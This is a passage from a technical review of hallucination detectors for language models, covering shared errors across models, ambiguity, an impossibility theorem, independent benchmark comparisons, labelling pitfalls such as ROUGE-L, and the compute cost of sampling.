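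This could help customers of closed models. They can't inspect those models' activations, but they could run an open verifier on the answers and use only s₂. They would still need labelled answers to train the classifier, and a verifier much weaker than the closed model might have too little factual knowledge to help.

### How often do different models share an error?

A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Other studies report much more overlap.

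*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

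The two studies use different denominators, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors. A second model answers 75 of those questions correctly, repeats the first model's error on 10 and gives a different wrong answer on 15. Tan and colleagues' measure divides the 10 repeated errors by all 100 questions, which gives an overlap of 10%. Kim and colleagues' measure divides them by the 25 questions both models got wrong, which gives 40%. The first figure is more relevant to detection, because a correct answer from the second model also exposes the error.

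Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the overlap too, because they leave few ways to be wrong and often include a tempting wrong option. In Althoubi's tests of a single model, wrong answers matched much more often on multiple-choice questions than on most of the open-ended maths.

In more recent multiple-choice tests, models also often made the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Ding compared GPT-4.1 and three Claude models in pairs. On the GPQA questions that both models in a pair missed, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Those percentages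 come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

Choosing a model from another developer may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

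p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

The experiments used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

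By this formula, if two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. A more accurate verifier from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text outputs, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one,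 because those verdicts are consistent.

Even so, a different model can be a much better check than a repeated request to the same one. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested recent models on pointing to objects in images. A second request to GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a request to a different, cheaper model exposed 14. For the remaining errors (83% with the same model and 39% with the other), both answers gave the same wrong point. The number of errors is small and the task is visual, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to factual questions.

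InterrogateLLM was also better at detecting hallucinations in Llama 2's answers when several models reconstructed the question. Together, these results give more reason to doubt an answer when a second model disagrees with it than to trust one when both models agree.

### Correct answers that disagree

Consistency checks can also flag correct answers. This happens when a question has many valid answers or several possible meanings, but it can even happen when there is only one right answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about a senator that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature 0 but often got wrong at higher temperatures. The disagreement was evidence that the model was unsure, but it counted against a correct answer.

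According to Suresh and colleagues, part of the problem is that a consistency score estimates whether a model's answers to a prompt can be trusted in general, so it is poorly suited to picking out the correct answers among the samples. A score for each answer, such as its degree in Lin and colleagues' network, partly solves this by favouring the most common answer, but it would still penalise a rare but valid one.

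Urlana and colleagues warn that many *Jeopardy!* clues are only hints and could have more than one correct answer, which might make the responses hard for HalluCounter to classify. They add that the model labelling their data sometimes failed to recognise a matching answer. If that model marks a valid alternative as wrong, a detector that flags it will appear to be right, and both errors may go unnoticed. They don't estimate how often this happened.

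One way to handle ambiguity is to ask how much of the disagreement would disappear if the question were clearer. If A is the answer and Z is the meaning that the model gives the question, then

H(A) = H(A | Z) + I(A; Z).

The total entropy H(A) is the average entropy that remains once the meaning is fixed, plus the entropy due to the choice of meaning. Researchers often call uncertainty from the question "aleatoric" and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge "epistemic".

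Suppose two bridges share a name, one opened in 1932 and the other in 1964. Asked when "the bridge" opened, a model gives each year in half of its samples, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it always answers correctly once the user specifies which bridge, H(A | Z) is 0 and all the uncertainty came from the question. If it still gives each year half the time, H(A | Z) is 0.69 and the uncertainty came from the model. A detector could estimate H(A | Z) by writing out the possible meanings and sampling answers to each, but it would need more requests and could miss a meaning the user had in mind.

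Clarifying the question wouldn't help with "Name a prime number below 20", which has one meaning and eight correct answers. It would be better to turn each answer into its own question, such as "Is 7 a prime number below 20?", and check whether the model answers that consistently. SAC3 would probably cause more false alarms, because a second model and several rewordings create more chances for a different correct answer.

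### What the impossibility theorem covers

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector that learns only from true statements cannot succeed in general. The theorem concerns a specific task, which differs from the one sampling methods perform, so the result is narrower than the limit on every kind of detector that the title suggests.

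Karbasi and colleagues represent a possible world by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, and so on, but doesn't know which one is the real world, K. An adversary shows it the statements in K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. The detector can also ask whether the language model would produce a given statement. It must decide whether G, the set of all statements the model can produce, is contained in K, which would mean that the model never produces a falsehood. The detector succeeds if its verdict is correct at every step from some point on.

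By the theorem, such a detector exists exactly when one can identify K from its true statements alone. E. Mark Gold began the study of that problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin later showed that identification is possible only for a very limited range of collections.

Detection fails in a small example where the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates unless the further world is real. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly until the detector's verdict is "hallucinates", which must happen eventually because world 1 might be real. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector gives the same verdict, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the further world is real and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector gives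 the wrong verdict infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues wrongly claim that no detector can succeed in their example, where the true statements in each world are the multiples of some number. The smallest number the adversary has shown will eventually be that number, which identifies the world. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

A second theorem shows that detection becomes possible for every such list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of these statements, and outputs "hallucinates" as soon as it finds one. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually appear among the labelled statements.

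Neither theorem limits how accurate a sampling method can be, so an AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy is compatible with both. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy judge individual answers, not whether a model ever produces a falsehood, and they can be useful despite making mistakes. The proofs also don't cover prompts. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to models that respond to prompts, but they haven't proved this.

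A detector that uses only the query and the sampled answers can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's largest city. That answer is wrong, but it would be right in a world where Canberra was the largest city. The query and samples would be the same in both worlds, so the detector must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one, even if it checks the answers against the question. It also needs some knowledge of which world it is in.

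Labelled examples can provide some of that knowledge, and Suresh and colleagues cite a result of this kind to justify training their detector on them. But the second theorem assumes that every false statement eventually appears with its label, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on a limited set of questions will recognise a falsehood it has never seen.

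## How do these detectors fare in independent tests, and what do they cost?

Agreement-based detectors have generally been less accurate in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Drawing the samples takes nearly all of the computing time, so also comparing each sample with the query would add little. None of the benchmarks below includes a detector that scores query-response alignment, so they don't show how much accuracy that comparison would add.

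### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues gave every detector the same responses, the same labels and, where it needed them, the same five samples per question. The table gives AUCs averaged over the 17 datasets:

| Detector | Evidence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Agreement | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
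| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement and probabilities | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's own verdict | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
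| MIND | Activations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Perplexity rises as the average log probability of the response's tokens falls. It needs no extra samples, yet it beats SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant on three of the four models. The two classifiers that use activations do better still, but Li and colleagues trained them on labelled answers from 60% of each dataset. They trained even MIND this way, although its inventors designed it to work without labels.

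Semantic entropy scores much lower here than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Part of the reason may be the implementation, which appears to weight each sample by the probability of its whole text. If the log probabilities of two long answers differ by 10, the more probable one counts about 22,000 times as much as the other. Almost all the weight then falls on a single answer, and the entropy is close to 0 whether or not the samples agree. The discrete version avoids this problem by counting every sample equally.

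Results also vary by task. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.81 on maths problems but 0.55 to 0.63 on writing programs, perhaps because NLI models learn from ordinary sentences. It scored 0.60 to 0.68 on choosing and calling software tools, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 for perplexity.

Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer to the question is correct. It roughly ties with SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant on the Llama models and leads it by 8 or 9 points on the Qwen models. This is the closest OpenHalDet comes to evidence that using the query helps, but the model judges the answer's truth, not its relevance, so the lead may have nothing to do with alignment between query and answer.

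Some of the individual scores are unreliable. Li and colleagues apparently used the test data to decide whether a high score from each detector meant a hallucination or a correct answer, and no AUC in their results is below 0.50. For Llama 3.2 3B, one programming dataset had only 33 test answers, probably 10 of one kind and 23 of the other, judging from the published scores. On a test that small, choosing the better direction afterwards would give a detector with random scores an average AUC of about 0.59 instead of 0.50.

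### When most answers are wrong, or almost none

*HalluScan* compares six detectors on 600 responses from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation has the highest AUC, at 0.688, followed by agreement among five samples at 0.638. An NLI check scores 0.584, semantic entropy 0.527, a language-model judge 0.510, and a check against retrieved documents 0.454.

These figures pool three datasets with very different error rates. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of those from Natural Questions and 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge. A rule that ignored the answers and ranked every TruthfulQA response as most suspect, then every Natural Questions response, then every ARC-Challenge response, would do well on the pooled data. Of the 88,479 pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, it would order 74,802 correctly and tie on 11,275, for an AUC of 0.91, far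 above that of any detector in the study. A detector that reads the query could learn this shortcut, so a pooled test would exaggerate the benefit of adding the query.

On ARC-Challenge, agreement has an AUC of 0.932, but the 200 responses include only five hallucinations, all from one model, SmolLM2. Among SmolLM2's answers alone, the AUC is 0.778, so the higher figure partly reflects a difference between SmolLM2 and the other models.

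*HalluScan* also reverses the scores of three detectors after comparing them with the labels. This lowered the pooled AUC of the check against retrieved documents to 0.454, from an implied 0.546. The paper suggests that semantic entropy needed reversing because small models converge on common misconceptions. But on TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke misconceptions, the original score did better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. Reversing semantic entropy helped most on ARC-Challenge, where it raised the AUC from 0.30 to 0.70, but that result is based on those five hallucinations.

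Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 across the six detectors of 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge.

### How the labelling rule picks the winner

Many studies label an answer as correct or wrong by how many words it shares with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Researchers often count an answer as wrong if its score is below 0.3.

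The rule penalises complete sentences. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or 0.29, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails. The rule can also pass a wrong answer, such as "1 October 1989", which scores 0.67 when the right answer is "1 October 1998".

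Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, scored the same detectors against ROUGE-L labels and against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference for meaning. These are the average AUCs over three sets of questions:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
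| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore measures how much a model's activations vary across samples. It beats semantic entropy on both models when answers are labeled by ROUGE-L, which matches words, but semantic entropy is the best detector on both when GPT-4o-mini labels them. This favors detectors based on agreement in meaning, which seem to depend less on the quirks of word matching than the alternatives do.

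The paper's most striking figure is a 45.9% drop in the AUC of perplexity on one set of questions for Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. Measured against the original score, the drop is 31%; the larger percentage comes from dividing the difference by the lower score.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. Measured against the human verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's labels had an F1 of 0.83 and ROUGE-L's had 0.57. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers. The researchers also found that simple measures of answer length rivalled semantic entropy and other detectors. Adding token and punctuation counts raised HalluCounter's accuracy about as much as adding the query scores did, so a test of alignment should also control for length.

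Two studies that use the same judge can still define the task differently. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination, which would favour an alignment check, while Li and colleagues exclude refusals.

In *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks and detectors, Belikova and Rykov do not compare detectors, but they show how much the choice of metric can matter. They treated one person's marking of the false words in a text as a detector's output and compared it with a broader marking by other people. When the first marking lay inside the second, it scored 0.03 under a metric that requires identical boundaries, 0.61 under one that counts shared characters, and 1.00 under one that accepts any marking inside the second.

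Two of the benchmarks in their review, FELM and DiaHalu, label irrelevance as a separate kind of error, so they would allow a better test of alignment. Running a detector on them with and without the query would show whether the query helps it detect irrelevance.

### When the wording gives the label away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. To test how much the wording revealed, the researchers computed a score from only the word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference. Its AUC was 0.98 on the question-answering part of HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Nobody could use this score in practice, because it requires the reference answer, but it shows that a detector could do well on HaluEval without measuring a model's uncertainty. ChatGPT wrote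 HaluEval's answers, so HalluCounter's large lead on that benchmark may also come partly from their wording.

On RAGTruth, where the prompt contains no answers, all 22 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. But in OpenHalDet, SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on questions from the same source.

The difference may come from who wrote the answers. RAGTruth supplies responses that older models wrote and people labelled. Li and colleagues had each model write its own responses, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu appear to have used RAGTruth's. If so, *PARALLAX* compared one model's samples with another model's response. Disagreement between them might mean only that the two models differ, so it is weak evidence that either was guessing.

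On HaluBench, the other dataset without answers in the prompt, two classifiers trained on activations reached about 0.91, while every detector that used no labels stayed near chance. Shortcuts may explain some of the 0.91 too, since the word-count classifier in *FlashAttention with Statistics* also did well on a version of HaluBench.

### Sampling takes nearly all the time

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on a single graphics processor, using Llama 3.2 3B. For 100 answers, SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant took 441 seconds, about 435 of which were spent generating the five samples. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Customers who can obtain token probabilities can therefore use perplexity, which is often the better detector and takes about a hundredth of the time.

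Those measurements also give a rough estimate of the computation an alignment check needs. With k samples, HalluCounter makes k² comparisons if it runs the NLI model on each pair of responses in both orders, and only k of those comparisons involve the query.

In the timing test, each sample took about 0.87 seconds and each NLI comparison at most 10 milliseconds. At those speeds, ten samples would take 8.7 seconds and the 90 comparisons among responses up to 0.9 seconds. The ten comparisons with the query would take up to 0.1 seconds, adding about 1% to the running time.

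### How many samples are enough?

Using fewer samples saves far more than leaving out the query. HalluCounter and SelfCheckGPT both lost little accuracy with only three or four samples. OpenHalDet and *HalluScan* both use five but don't test other numbers.

A simple calculation suggests why the gains shrink. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p, the chance that all k samples repeat it is pᵏ:

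| Samples | Comparisons with the query | Comparisons among responses | All repeat it, p = 0.5 | All repeat it, p = 0.8 | All repeat it, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 13% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 36% |

Three samples usually show disagreement when the model gives an answer half the time, but even 20 will often show none when it gives the answer 95% of the time. Extra samples help most in the middle column of probabilities, but they also reveal more disagreement about correct answers, so the AUC may not rise much.

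Another approach is to reduce the computation needed for each sample. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, noticed that sampled answers often begin alike. With Llama 2 7B, more than 70% of pairs shared their opening words, as when several answers start "The capital of Brazil is". Their software stores the model's calculations for each finished answer. As long as a new answer repeats the beginning of a stored one, the software reuses those calculations instead of running the model again. Reusing them doesn't change the probabilities of the answers.

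A second step does change them, by gradually lowering the temperature for words that seem to add little, so that more answers begin alike and the software can reuse more computation. Gao and colleagues identify these words by how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembles that of the end of the prompt. Together, the two steps made sampling up to three times faster with no loss of AUC. Only someone who runs the model can use these steps, so they don't help customers who send queries to a company's servers.

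### Reasoning models

Most of these results come from models that answer directly. A model that reasons first produces much longer samples. In Li and colleagues' timing test, samples averaged 45 tokens, so five came to about 225. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, five samples would take about 10,225 tokens, or 45 times as many. Reusing shared openings would probably save little, because chains of reasoning soon diverge. If the detector compared only the final answers, the comparisons would take the same amount of computation as before, so an alignment check would be an even smaller part of the total.

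It is less clear that the extra samples would be worth paying for. Hussain and Kantarcioglu included two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the detectors that use no labels also performed near chance on these models on HaluBench. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3, reasoning made wrong answers less common but more similar to each other. In Ding's tests, even Claude Opus 4.7 often repeated the same wrong answer across samples when questions were very hard. Broad tests of agreement between samples from the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

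A detector's warnings also become less reliable as the model it checks becomes more accurate. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If 74% of the model's answers are hallucinations, as on Natural Questions in *HalluScan*, 91% of the flagged answers are hallucinations. If only 5% of the model's answers are hallucinations, that share falls to 16%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A user would then have to check about six flagged answers to find one hallucination.
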